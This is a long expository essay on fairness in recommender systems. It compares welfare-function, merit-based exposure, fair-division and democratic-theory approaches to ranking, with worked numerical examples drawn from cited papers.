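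Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure of society, the way its major institutions distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that researchers in fair machine learning apply these principles to conduct they were never designed to govern. It adds that Rawls offered an "ideal theory", not rules for present-day conditions. A defender could reply that a platform through which most of a country finds its news or its jobs has become a major institution. That is plausible for a few of the largest platforms, but not for a music app with many competitors. Diaz's more modest argument starts from librarians' codes of ethics, which often include equal access to information. If a search system is designed with the same aim, its designers have reason to look at its worst-served users,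 whether or not the system is part of the basic structure.

The difference principle works strangely even for creators, because exposure is limited. Rawls allows inequality where it makes the worst-off better off, as when higher pay for some people enlarges the whole economy. In the model of Do and colleagues, the number of users and places in the feed fixes total exposure. Any inequality then leaves someone below the average, so maximin applied to creators alone requires equal exposure. On real platforms, popular creators may attract new users and enlarge everyone's audience. A Rawlsian could accept their advantage for that reason, but the model can't represent this effect. Do and Usunier list changing populations and feedback among what their own static model omits.

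*FuturICT* (2012) raises a related problem about positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. The difference principle favours shares of 15, 10 and 5 over shares of 6, 5 and 4, because the smallest share is larger. That makes sense for apples, but with access to data, someone who has 5 when a rival has 15 may be in a weaker position than someone who has 4 when the rival has 6. The same could be true of exposure for a small news outlet competing with a giant for advertisers.

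These objections don't affect prioritarians who never appealed to Rawls, because they can say that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, whatever the good is and whoever distributes it. But they have to say what "worse off" means, and most of them mean a person's life as a whole, while the welfare function counts only what people get from the feed. Including the rest of people's lives can change which outcome scores higher. With an exponent of 0.5, utilities of 4 and 5 score higher than utilities of 1 and 9. If both people also have 10 units of welfare from the rest of their lives, the first pair becomes 14 and 15, which scores 7.61, and the second becomes 11 and 19, which scores 7.68, so the order reverses. Utility from the feed also can't show that a badly served user is otherwise fortunate, or that a well-served one is ill and lonely. A platform has no good way to find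 this out, and most users wouldn't want it to try.

### Who chooses the numbers

Do and colleagues say they don't aim to define suitable parameters and that the choice depends on the application. A platform could set λ to 0.001 and both exponents to 0.99, change almost nothing, and truthfully call the result Lorenz-efficient. Rigobon proposes using the risk appetite of the people affected, which would at least bring in evidence from outside the company. But how much risk a person would accept for herself is a different question from how much she thinks others should give up for the worst-off. Diaz bases the choice on the organisation's purpose, suggesting averages for a company that wants to maximise engagement and the worst case for a provider committed to equal access.

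Another problem on the creators' side is that the function counts items, not people. With an exponent of 0.5, one item with an exposure of 100 contributes 10 to the sum, while a hundred items with an exposure of 1 each contribute 100 in total. The function would reward a publisher for cutting one long video into a hundred short ones, and a spammer for posting all day. Do and colleagues describe a version that adds up each producer's exposure before applying the exponent. This removes the reward for posting more, but producers could still gain by opening more accounts.

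### Users the system knows little about

A low predicted utility may mean that the catalogue has little for a user, or only that the system doesn't know what she likes. Suppose the model predicts the same low value for every song for a new user. She looks badly off, so the algorithm gives her priority by multiplying her values by a large factor. But her values are all equal, so this doesn't change their order. The bonus for songs with little exposure alone decides the ranking, and she gets the songs that the system shows least to everyone else.

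Do and colleagues prove a limit on how much true welfare a system can lose by optimising estimates. The limit rises with the errors in the estimates and with the steepest slope of ψ for any user or creator. A low exponent gives strong priority to the worse-off, but it also weakens this guarantee because it makes the slope very steep for people with little utility. Do and Usunier say that their method doesn't address biased estimates.

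Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a system that makes the worst-off user as well off as possible, subject to a minimum for every item. They divide each user's utility by the most that user could get, so that someone who likes nothing much doesn't dominate the result. They prove that, in the worst case, such a system recommends the least popular items to users whose preferences are uncertain, even though it is designed to help the worst-off user. Adding a term for fairness to users doesn't necessarily solve this, because the system calculates that term from the same poor estimates.

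They also built a prototype that recommends new papers from the preprint site arXiv. Users with less data got poor recommendations, but on average the minimum for items didn't make this worse. Helping creators doesn't always make users worse off. If half the users love one item and half love another, everybody can have their favourite and both items get an audience. But if everyone loves the same item, showing users the other one makes them worse off. In the prototype, groups with similar tastes likewise faced a steeper trade-off than groups with varied ones. The harm to poorly understood users therefore seems to be a real risk but not inevitable, and a platform would have to measure it on its own data. For a new user, a few questions at sign-up would probably help more than a lower exponent, because her answers would improve the estimates themselves.

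## Exposure by merit and the fair-division alternative

Do and colleagues' welfare function gives an obscure band extra exposure because it is obscure. The band's quality counts only through its effect on listeners. People who believe in desert would object that creators should get attention because they have earned it. Sorting by predicted quality does not fully meet this objection, because it puts better items first but ignores how much better they are.

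Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A sort puts the men in the first three places. With the usual attention weights, the men then have an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. A gap of 0.03 in average relevance has cost the women 45% of the exposure the men get. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, which seems to refer to the difference of 0.32 between the averages.)

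### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims keep usefulness to the employer as the objective and add a constraint on exposure:

E(G₁) / M(G₁) = E(G₂) / M(G₂)

Here E(G) is the average exposure of the members of group G, and M(G) is their average relevance. In the example, the men should get 0.79/0.76, or 1.04, times the women's exposure, which means 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. This makes the ranking only slightly less useful to employers. In a nearly identical example, even exactly equal exposure reduced the ranking's usefulness by only 0.4%.

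Equal exposure makes a ranking much less useful when the groups differ a lot in relevance. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still give them roughly every second place. The merit constraint avoids this, but sometimes no ranking can satisfy it. The first three of six places get 1.82 times the exposure of the last three, so if one group is three times as relevant as the other, even sorting strictly by relevance gives the more relevant group less than its share. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from outside both groups, who can fill some of the places between them.

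The constraint also does not reduce the steep drop in exposure within each group. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) therefore applies the idea to individuals. It borrows the principle of equity from economics and psychology, where it means that people receive in proportion to what they contribute. A ranking has equity of attention if attention divided by relevance is the same for everyone in it.

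A single list almost never achieves this, because attention falls from place to place in a pattern that has nothing to do with the relevance of the items. Biega and colleagues therefore require it only of the totals over a series of rankings, which they call amortised fairness. For each new list, their algorithm picks the order that minimises

Σᵢ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |

where Aᵢ is all the attention that person i has received so far, including from the new list, and Rᵢ is all the relevance they have accumulated.

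Suppose two drivers have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 for every ride request, and only the first place gets any attention. On the first request, ranking the better driver first leaves a total discrepancy of 0.8 between cumulative attention and relevance, while the other order leaves 1.2, so the better driver goes first. On the second request, repeating that order would raise the discrepancy to 1.6, while switching lowers it to 0.4, so the other driver goes first. After five requests, the better driver has had three first places and the other driver has had two, in proportion to their relevances, whereas sorting by relevance would have given the better driver all five.

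The algorithm also has to keep each list above a minimum quality. On the measure that Biega and colleagues use, a list with the weaker driver on top has 62% of the quality of the best list, so a minimum of 70% would block every switch. Another problem is that total exposure doesn't show which places in the lists it came from. *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank* (2021) criticises earlier algorithms for checking only overall fairness and ignoring the top few places. A job applicant could receive a full share of exposure from places near the bottom of many lists and never get an interview.

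### What "merit" measures

*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, explains that such rules give documents as much exposure as they "deserve" based on their relevance. The survey rightly puts "deserve" in quotation marks. Biega and colleagues use the system's predicted relevance as a stand-in for worth and assume that it is proportional to true relevance. But most systems learn to predict relevance from clicks, and people mostly click on results near the top, so measured merit depends partly on past exposure.

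Suppose two articles are equally good, so that 20% of the people who look at either one click on it. One is in first place and the other is in second, where 63% as many people look. If 100 people look at the first article, it gets 20 clicks and the second gets 12.6. If a system measures merit by clicks, the second article will appear to deserve 63% of the first one's exposure, which is what it already has. Any other division of exposure between them would appear justified in the same way.

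If the articles differ slightly in click rate, the gap in their exposure grows. Suppose 22% of the people who look at one article click on it, and 20% of those who look at the other do. The articles start with equal exposure, and each week the system sets exposure in proportion to the previous week's clicks. The better article gets 1.1 times the other's exposure after one week and 1.21 times after two. By the fifth week the rule calls for a ratio of 1.61, which is more than the system can provide by always ranking the better article first, so the constraint produces the winner-take-all ranking it was meant to prevent. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) warns of this "rich-get-richer" effect, which can occur even when a system enforces merit-based exposure.

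Engineers can correct for position by dividing an item's clicks by the attention its position gets. In the first example, 12.6/0.63 = 20, so the two articles have equal corrected click counts. Engineers can estimate the attention weights by experimentally changing the order of results. The 2019 paper describes an algorithm that learns corrected estimates of merit and enforces the exposure constraint at the same time. It also proves that simply combining the standard methods for the two tasks doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

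The correction works only if the attention weights are right. According to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), items that stand out visually can draw more attention than their position predicts. The system would then count the effect of a bright thumbnail as merit.

Proportionality also requires more from the scores than sorting does, because their ratios matter. If an engineer adds 1 to every score, the order stays the same, but scores of 0.8 and 0.4 become 1.8 and 1.4, and the first item is now due about 1.3 times the other's exposure instead of twice as much. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) points out that scores from conventional ranking methods aren't necessarily meaningful in themselves, so a merit constraint needs an explicit estimate of relevance.

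Correcting for position doesn't help when the audience itself is prejudiced. Singh and Joachims note that the gap of 0.03 between the men and the women could arise because 3% of employers are biased, a problem they don't try to solve. In that case, the biased employers saw the women's profiles and rejected them, so even perfectly measured clicks would understate the women's merit. When designers suspect such a bias and can't confidently correct it, Biega and colleagues recommend equality of attention, which ignores relevance. They also recommend it for lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election website.

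Relevance is also a narrow measure of desert. Biega and colleagues quote a description of equity as accounting for differences in "effort, in productivity, or in contribution". Relevance measures contribution at best. A band in an unfashionable genre will have low relevance however many years it has practised.

### More inequality and less satisfaction

Even with perfect estimates of relevance, the rule can leave users worse off without spreading exposure more evenly. Do and colleagues prove this for "quality-weighted exposure", their name for the same idea. They define an item's quality as the sum of its values to all users, and each item's target share of total exposure equals its share of total quality.

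In their example with three users and three items, each feed has one place. Every user has a different favourite, worth 1 to that user. The third user's favourite is also worth 0.5 to each of the other two users, and every other value is zero. If the system shows everyone their favourite, each user gets the highest possible utility, 1, and all three items get the same exposure, also 1.

The qualities, however, are 1, 1 and 2, because the third item gets credit as the second choice of two users, so it should get half of all exposure. To achieve this, the system must show it to each of the first two users a quarter of the time, in place of their favourite. The exposures become 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, and total user utility falls from 3 to 2.75. With more users and items in the same pattern, the loss approaches one sixth of all user utility.

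The welfare function proposed by Do and colleagues would show everyone their favourite, because its rankings are Lorenz-efficient. The problem also arose in their tests on Last.fm data, where a ranking from the welfare function was better than a quality-weighted ranking on both the users' and the artists' curves.

Someone who thinks items should get the exposure they deserve won't object to the inequality itself, since the third item is more widely liked. The users' loss is harder to defend, because all of the item's extra exposure comes from people who would rather have seen something else.

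### Items that would prefer a lottery

Joachims later criticized the approach he had helped to start. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) first object that nobody has justified the rule that converts merit into exposure. If two items have merits of 1.3 and 0.7, exposure proportional to merit gives the better one 65% of the total. Exposure proportional to the square of merit would give it 78%, and to the square root, 58%. All three rules give the better item more exposure, and Saito and Joachims see no principled reason to choose the first.

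They also argue that creators care about exposure only for what it brings them. A hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while showing the men mainly for well-paid jobs and the women for badly paid ones. Saito and Joachims therefore measure the "impact" of a ranking on an item, which in their main analysis is the expected number of interested people who see it. In the notation for user utility, this is

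Imp(j) = Σᵢ Σₖ μᵢⱼ · vₖ · Pᵢ(j, k)

where μᵢⱼ is now the relevance of item j to user i.

Making each item's impact proportional to its merit doesn't work. Singh and Joachims had already noticed that this leads to a random ranking. If an item's impact is its exposure times its relevance, and this has to be proportional to its relevance, then every item must have the same exposure. Saito and Joachims turn instead to the economics of fair division, which studies how to share out goods among people who value them differently. The goods here are places in users' feeds, and they propose two requirements:

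- **Envy-freeness.** No item would have a greater impact if it had another item's places instead of its own.
- **Dominance over uniform ranking.** Every item has at least the impact it would have if the system shuffled every feed at random, and at least one item has more.

Their example has two stories and two readers, each with one visible place in their feed. Story A has a relevance of 0.8 to the first reader and 0.5 to the second, and story B has relevances of 0.3 and 0.4. Summed over both readers, the merits are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

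| Rule | Exposure of A and B | Impact on A | Impact on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 2 and 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure by merit | 1.3 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 1 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Exposure by merit fails both tests. Story B's impact is 0.28, less than the 0.35 it would get from a random order. In A's places, B would get 0.3 from the first reader and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from the second, for a total of 0.42. This is more than its current 0.28, so the rankings are not envy-free.

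Saito and Joachims prove that both failures can grow with market size. They construct a market in which all users agree about which items are better. With 100 users and 100 items, the least popular item gets at most 4% of the impact it would have in a random ranking, and its impact would increase at least fiftyfold if it were given the most popular item's places. This result is less shocking than it sounds, because the least popular item is only a hundredth as relevant as the most popular one.

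### Maximising the product of impacts

The last row of the table shows the proposed fair-division alternative, in which the system chooses the rankings that maximize the product of all items' impacts, a quantity economists call Nash social welfare. In the example, the system shows story A to the first reader and story B to the second. The product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, compared with 0.27 for exposure by merit and zero for the sort. Neither story would have more impact if the two swapped places, and both have more impact than they would in a random order.

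Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms. Do and colleagues' function also sums logarithms for creators when the exponent is 0, but it uses exposure where Saito and Joachims use impact. Taking logarithms makes the problem convex, so standard methods can solve it efficiently.

If only the first place in each feed gets any attention, the solution is envy-free, at least as good as a random order for every item, and Pareto optimal, meaning that no item could gain without another losing. With more visible places, only Pareto optimality is certain. The other two properties hold approximately if every item has more near-twins, items with almost the same relevance to each user, than there are visible places. The closer the twins are, the smaller the possible envy. This condition is plausible for a large catalogue of pop songs but less so for local newspapers.

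In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, Saito and Joachims varied how concentrated popularity was. At the highest concentration, sorting by relevance left 80% of items with over 10% less impact than they would have had in a random order, compared with 40% of items under exposure by merit. Under the product rule, no item lost that much and there was almost no envy. But users were worse off under this rule, because their total utility fell as popularity became more concentrated, while it rose under the other two rules.

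To soften the trade-off, Saito and Joachims raise each item's impact to the power of its merit^α before multiplying. Setting α to 0 gives the plain product, and larger values favour popular items. With α = 1, envy in the simulations was over 40% lower than under exposure by merit, and users lost at most about 4% of their utility. The results on real data were mixed. On the Delicious dataset, which they adapted by treating labels as items and the things labelled as users, this version gave users slightly more utility than exposure by merit and spread impact more fairly, but it produced more envy.

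The product has no separate term for users. Users benefit as a group because their total utility equals the total impact on items, but nothing protects an individual user whom the catalogue serves badly.

### Fairness on both sides of a match

On a dating or recruitment site, the people who receive recommendations are also the people being recommended. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) extends the product rule to this case. In its model, two people match only if each applies to the other, and a person's utility is their expected number of matches. A policy is "doubly envy-free" if nobody on either side would expect more matches if they had someone else's places in the lists shown to the other side.

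A random order always meets this condition but wastes many possible matches. Tomita and Yokoyama maximise one product for each side. Because the joint problem isn't convex, their algorithm alternates between the two sides, improving one side's product while holding the other side's recommendations fixed. If it settles on recommendations that are best for both sides, the result is doubly envy-free when only the first place counts, and approximately so otherwise, again assuming everyone has enough near-twins.

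The product rule loses more matches when people's popularity is more unequal. In simulations with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, it produced 2% fewer matches than a rule maximising total matches under moderate inequality, and 12% fewer under strong inequality. In the strong case, however, it reduced the number of pairs in which one person envied another from about 2,465 to 2.

Tomita and Yokoyama also used preferences estimated from the behaviour of 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform. The match-maximising rule gave 111 expected matches and 765 cases of envy, and the product rule gave 90 matches and 45 cases. Losing 19% of matches is a large loss for a site that exists to make them, though Tomita and Yokoyama call such match rates competitive. Even the match-maximising rule produced fewer than 1% of the 79,600 cases of envy possible in a group of this size. However,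 counting cases doesn't show how strong the envy was, and the product rule also spread the matches more evenly on both sides.

On data from a speed-dating experiment with about 550 people, the product rule gave 27% fewer matches than the best alternative. Some of this loss may come from a faster, approximate algorithm that the team needed for the larger group. On the Japanese data, the approximate version gave 79 matches instead of 90. All these figures come from simulated matches in which the estimated preferences stay fixed.

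### How a defender of merit could reply

Envy-freeness and dominance over a random ranking both assume that all items start with equal claims. When only the first place counts, the product rule gives the same result as a market in which every item receives an equal budget to spend on places in users' feeds. Someone who thinks items should get the exposure they deserve would ask why story B, which readers like about half as much as story A, should have the same budget. If B deserves less than an equal share, it deserves to do worse than it would in a random ranking. Saito and Joachims answer that such items suffer active harm and will probably leave the platform. A platform could check whether they leave. But an item suffers harm only if it was entitled to its share of a random ranking, and the two sides disagree about that entitlement.

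The defender can also explain why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than to its square. If merit is the number of people who would be interested in an item, proportionality gives every interested person equal weight. Under the square, each additional admirer of a popular item would bring it more exposure than an additional admirer would bring an obscure one. Saito and Joachims face a similar choice when they set α. They show that if impact simply means exposure, a version of envy-freeness that weights claims by merit, with α = 1, is identical to equity of attention. A defender could accept their argument for measuring impact and still insist on unequal claims. In the two-story example, α = 1 gives impacts of 0.85 and 0.36, which favors A slightly more than the plain product does and still passes both tests, although it won't pass them in every market.

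A defender of merit-based exposure has to concede more to answer the example from Do and colleagues, which depends on giving an item credit for users who have something better to see. The defender could count only what an item adds beyond the user's next-best option, but the three items would then have merits of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the third would still be due half of all exposure. Counting only first choices would make the merits equal and remove the problem, but a widely liked second choice would then have no merit at all. Under either definition, an item's merit would also change whenever a competitor joined the platform, which is odd if merit is supposed to be something the creator has earned.

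Fair division also has the trouble with clicks, because impact depends on estimated relevance too. Saito and Joachims found that their rule still performed well when they added errors to the relevance scores in their simulations, but those errors were random and equally likely to help or hurt any item. Errors from past exposure consistently favour the items already at the top.

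## Democratic theories as targets for news recommenders

A news recommender affects more people than its readers and the creators who want to be seen. A reader who never hears about a proposed law can still vote for the politicians who will pass it, and everybody in the country will live under it. Theories of democracy differ on what citizens need to hear, so they lead to different targets for the same feed.

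### Four models of democracy

Helberger's *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* uses four models of democracy to explain how designers would have to build a recommender to advance democratic values. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), by Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues, turns those models into metrics.

Suppose parliament is debating a cap on rents. In one newspaper, 80% of the articles on the subject argue against the cap and 20% argue for it. One of the paper's readers mostly reads about football.

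Under the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, so the recommender gives a football fan articles about football, written in the style she likes. It should also tell her about major issues, especially before an election, but it may fill her feed with cat videos and celebrity news if she has chosen them. Under the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in public life. Readers may get different articles but should see the same topics, so the football fan also sees coverage of a debate about rent, explained at her level. The recommender shows viewpoints in proportion to their weight in society.

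Supporters of the deliberative model think that people form political views by weighing arguments, including unwelcome ones. In a debate about rent, their feed gives both sides equal space and favours calm, balanced articles. Supporters of the critical model object that calm debate hides inequality and suits people who already talk like the elite. Their feed promotes the views of tenants and others whom the press rarely quotes, and it allows angry articles.

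The table shows the five metrics and the value a designer would aim for under each model. For calibration, a low score means the feed is close to the reader's habits.

| Metric | What it measures | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Distance from the topics the reader has read before | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Distance from the reader's usual level | Low | Low | – | – |
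| Fragmentation | How far different readers get different stories | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Emotional strength of the articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Balance of viewpoints | – | As in society | Equal | Inverse of society |
| Alternative voices | Presence of people from minorities | – | Medium | – | High |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the critical model. In the text, they call for low fragmentation because imbalances of power concern society as a whole, but they leave the fragmentation entry blank in their table.

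They include activation because psychologists have linked collective action to strong emotion, particularly anger combined with a belief that the group can succeed. A deliberative editor would count the extra anger that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranked feed as a failure, but a critical editor might welcome it, depending on who was angry and about what.

### Measuring the distance from a target

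Computer scientists usually define the diversity of a list as the average difference between its items. A list containing a football report, a recipe and three articles against the rent cap would score well if their vocabularies differed, even though it has only one political viewpoint. The 2020 metrics avoid this problem, but they use different scales and mostly ignore the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) therefore expresses all five metrics as distances between two distributions.

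One distribution describes the feed. Each article counts for 1 divided by its rank, so the top article has a weight of 1, the next 1/2 and the one after that 1/3. The share of viewpoint x in the feed is then

Q(x) = (total weight of articles with viewpoint x) / (total weight of all articles)

The other distribution, P, is what the designer compares the feed with. It can be the pool of available articles, the reader's history, another reader's feed or a chosen target. If M is the average of P and Q, the distance between them is

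D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σₓ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σₓ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/M(x)) )

Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

If we treat the newspaper's pool as representative of society, the participatory target in the rent debate is 80% against the cap and 20% for it. The deliberative target is 50% for each side, and the critical target is 20% against and 80% for. The table shows how far three short feeds are from each target.

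| Articles in order | Weighted share for the cap | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, against, for | 18% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| For, against, against | 55% | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| For, for, against | 82% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

A different feed fits each model best. The feeds in the top two rows contain the same number of articles from each side, so a metric that ignores rank would score them equally, but moving the supporting article to the top changes the feed from nearly participatory to nearly deliberative.

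A score is meaningful only if the designer chooses the right distribution for P. *RADio* compares activation, representation and alternative voices with the pool by default, and in an extended version of *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) treat a large distance from the pool as a step towards the critical model. But a feed can differ from the pool in either direction. A feed with three articles against the cap and none in favour is 0.33 away from the pool, slightly further than the feed that opens with a supporting article. By this reading, the feed without any minority view would be the more critical one. The 2020 version of representation avoids this mistake by inverting the target distribution and aiming for a distance of zero.

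Activation has the same problem. The 2020 formula subtracts the average emotional strength of the pool from that of the feed, so a positive score means a more emotional feed. The *RADio* version measures only the size of the difference, so a feed of unusually bland articles can score as high as a feed of unusually angry ones.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied their metrics to six recommenders, using records of what people read on Microsoft's news site in late 2019. On representation, four neural recommenders differed from the pool by 0.12 to 0.14, and a random selection differed by 0.26. The random selection also differed most from the pool on alternative voices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the literal reading of these scores, which would make random selection the best of the six for an editor who follows the critical model. They say developers would have to optimise for that model's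 values directly.

The data behind these scores are also crude. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' software counted someone as a minority voice if it recognised the name as a person's but couldn't link it to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include a wealthy landlord without a page and exclude a well-known politician from an ethnic minority. They call the method "largely oversimplified". Even a correct label would show only that an article mentions someone, and the article may be attacking them. The distance formula also ignores how similar viewpoints are, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts the same as replacing it with a far-right party.

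Later researchers have had to decide for themselves how to interpret the scores. *D-RDW* (2025) reports results on Danish news in which parties and sentiments appear unequally, so it treats a large distance from the dataset as a success. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that no score is good or bad in itself.

### Steering the mix of news across readers

*RADio* evaluates a feed after a recommender has produced it. Heitz, in *Classification of Normative Recommender Systems*, points out that a metric used this way can't influence what anyone reads. Reranking can, but only with the articles that an earlier stage selected.

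Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a simple form of reranking called NAILS. It starts from a trained recommender's estimate of the probability that a reader will choose each article. If each article belongs to one category, NAILS changes the probability as follows:

new probability = old probability × (target share of the category) / (current share of the category)

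The current share is the category's share of the model's predictions across all readers. NAILS then rescales each reader's probabilities so they add up to 1. The model needs no retraining. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mix of new and old probabilities.

Suppose a newspaper has two readers. The model predicts 95% sport and 5% politics for one, and 65% sport and 35% politics for the other, so sport averages 80%. The editors want half sport and half politics. NAILS multiplies sport by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and politics by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After rescaling, the sports fan gets 83% sport and the other reader gets 32%. Each reader sees more politics, but the sports fan still sees mostly sport.

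The average is now 57% sport instead of the target 50%, because NAILS rescales each reader's probabilities separately, which undoes part of the correction. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that their method only approximates the target.

They tested it on EB-NeRD, a dataset from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet covering over a million readers and 125,000 articles. One target was the mix of categories in the lists of articles that editors had made available, and the other gave every category an equal share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to match a target. The table shows the setting of λ at which each method came closest to the target. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, averaged over each reader's top ten articles. Coverage is the share of available articles that reached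 at least one reader's top ten.

| Target | Method | Distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | No adjustment | 3.80 | 88% |
| Editors' mix | NAILS | 3.42 | 92% |
| Editors' mix | CaliRec | 0.50 | 85% |
| Equal shares | No adjustment | 4.87 | 88% |
| Equal shares | NAILS | 3.16 | 86% |
| Equal shares | CaliRec | 0.03 | 77% |

NAILS looks weak by this measure because it targets the mix across all readers, whereas CaliRec adjusts each list. When Kruse and colleagues pooled everyone's recommendations, NAILS came closer to the editors' mix and CaliRec came closer to equal shares. Targeting the editors' mix made both methods slightly better at ranking articles readers clicked above those they didn't, while targeting equal shares generally made them worse.

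A second version of NAILS draws articles at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable ones. It covered every available article and was 2.03 away from the editors' mix. Almost all of this improvement came from the random draw, because drawing at random without any adjustment gave a distance of 2.06.

These results all come from past records, so they don't show how readers would respond to the new feeds over time. The experiment also didn't test any of Helberger's models. The editors' mix is what a tabloid already offers, including a lot of entertainment and crime, and giving sport and opinion equal shares doesn't give political viewpoints equal shares. An editor could use viewpoints instead of categories if the newspaper had reliable labels for them.

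That editor would also have to decide whether the target applies to each reader or only to all readers combined. If half the readers see only articles for the rent cap and the other half see only articles against it, the recommendations are balanced overall, but no reader sees an opposing argument. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no single list has to cover the full range of opinion as long as the recommendations together do. This is too weak for the deliberative model, which aims to confront people with views they hadn't considered. A deliberative editor would need to set a minimum for each reader, at least over several weeks.

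### Communicative justice

Helberger's models concern news, but people also argue about politics, organise and make friends on the same platforms. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar looks for principles that cover all public communication online.

Lazar thinks freedom of expression, the obvious candidate, gives little guidance on how to rank posts, although he defends it as a basic right grounded in each person's authority over her own mind and body. Theories of free speech are mostly about when powerful institutions should not interfere, but a platform can't avoid interfering, because any order of posts helps some speakers and holds back others. A person can express herself alone, but to communicate she needs other people's attention, and her authority over her own mind and body doesn't extend to that. Two platforms could permit the same speech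 and still give speakers very different audiences. Lazar compares a platform to an authority that designs a community's language and can revise it at any time. A rule against silencing people would give that authority very little guidance on what the language should be like.

Some theorists defend a broader freedom of expression that includes a right to reach an audience and the audience's interest in not being misled. Lazar agrees with much of this, but says these concerns are really about communication and involve equality and collective self-government as well as freedom. He therefore proposes a theory of communicative justice.

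The theory begins with what people gain from communicating. They have an interest in being acknowledged, in real conversation and in being treated as equals. Communication also brings knowledge, joint action, a sense of identity and entertainment. Lazar adds a collective good to these individual interests, "civic robustness", which is the extent to which people in a society can come together as a public in response to those who govern them. Such a public holds the powerful to account and provides a basis for acting together.

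Platforms should promote these interests but not just maximise them, because people also have claims to fair shares. For speakers, Lazar adapts Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Talent and effort may affect the size of a speaker's audience, but race and gender should not. For audiences, he gives priority to people in marginalised groups, whose position in society should not leave them less well served. In the welfare function of Do and colleagues, by contrast, a rich listener with unusual taste can count as badly off. Lazar also allows trade-offs between speakers and audiences, whereas Rawls would put equal opportunity first.

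Lazar wants platforms to measure these interests and adjust their designs, though he admits that this is hard. Measuring some of them is feasible. A platform could compare the exposure of different groups of speakers, although it would first need an unbiased estimate of talent, and estimating talent from clicks has the same problem as estimating merit from them. It could also use surveys to test what people know. Esteem is harder to measure, because Lazar means sustained attention that requires some effort from the listener, and viewing time doesn't show whether people gave that kind of attention or were tempted to keep watching.

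Civic robustness is the hardest of all to quantify. It is partly a capacity to organise, and a year without protests may mean that people had nothing to protest about or that they couldn't have organised if they did. It also requires common knowledge, meaning that people must be well informed and know that others are too. The fragmentation metric can show that two people received the same story, but not that each knows the other did. Civic robustness also depends on trust and toleration, which Lazar thinks platforms may best promote indirectly. Field experiments such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can test whether a change in ranking reduces hostility.

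Lazar also disagrees with part of the deliberative model. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung want a norm of justifying one's positions by appeal to the common good. Lazar replies that privileged people find such a norm easier to follow, and that being good at arguing doesn't make someone right. He asks only that people tolerate and trust one another enough to listen and to accept fair decisions. On this view, an angry article about rents isn't a problem in itself, so low activation would be a poor target.

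### Who may choose the target

In the rent example, supporters of the cap get about 20%, 50% or 80% of the feed, depending on the model. Landlords and tenants could easily work out which model to lobby for. An operator who picks one therefore seems to take a side in the dispute, even if the formula doesn't mention rents.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues reply that no model is inherently better than the others, and that each news organisation should choose one that fits its mission. They want editors, engineers and managers to agree first on the recommender's purpose, then on what to measure, what to compare it with and how large the distance between the two should be. This extends a responsibility that editors already have. A newspaper with a declared political line already takes sides, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper.

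An operator also cannot avoid the question by leaving everything to readers' choices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues observe that most current recommenders follow the liberal model, though nobody intended them to. Lazar considers a feed sorted by time as a neutral alternative and grants that it has one advantage, since nobody places themselves above others by judging which posts are good for them. But it leaves users to do the filtering and gives up the chance to direct shared attention to a common problem, and the rest of the platform's design still depends on value judgements.

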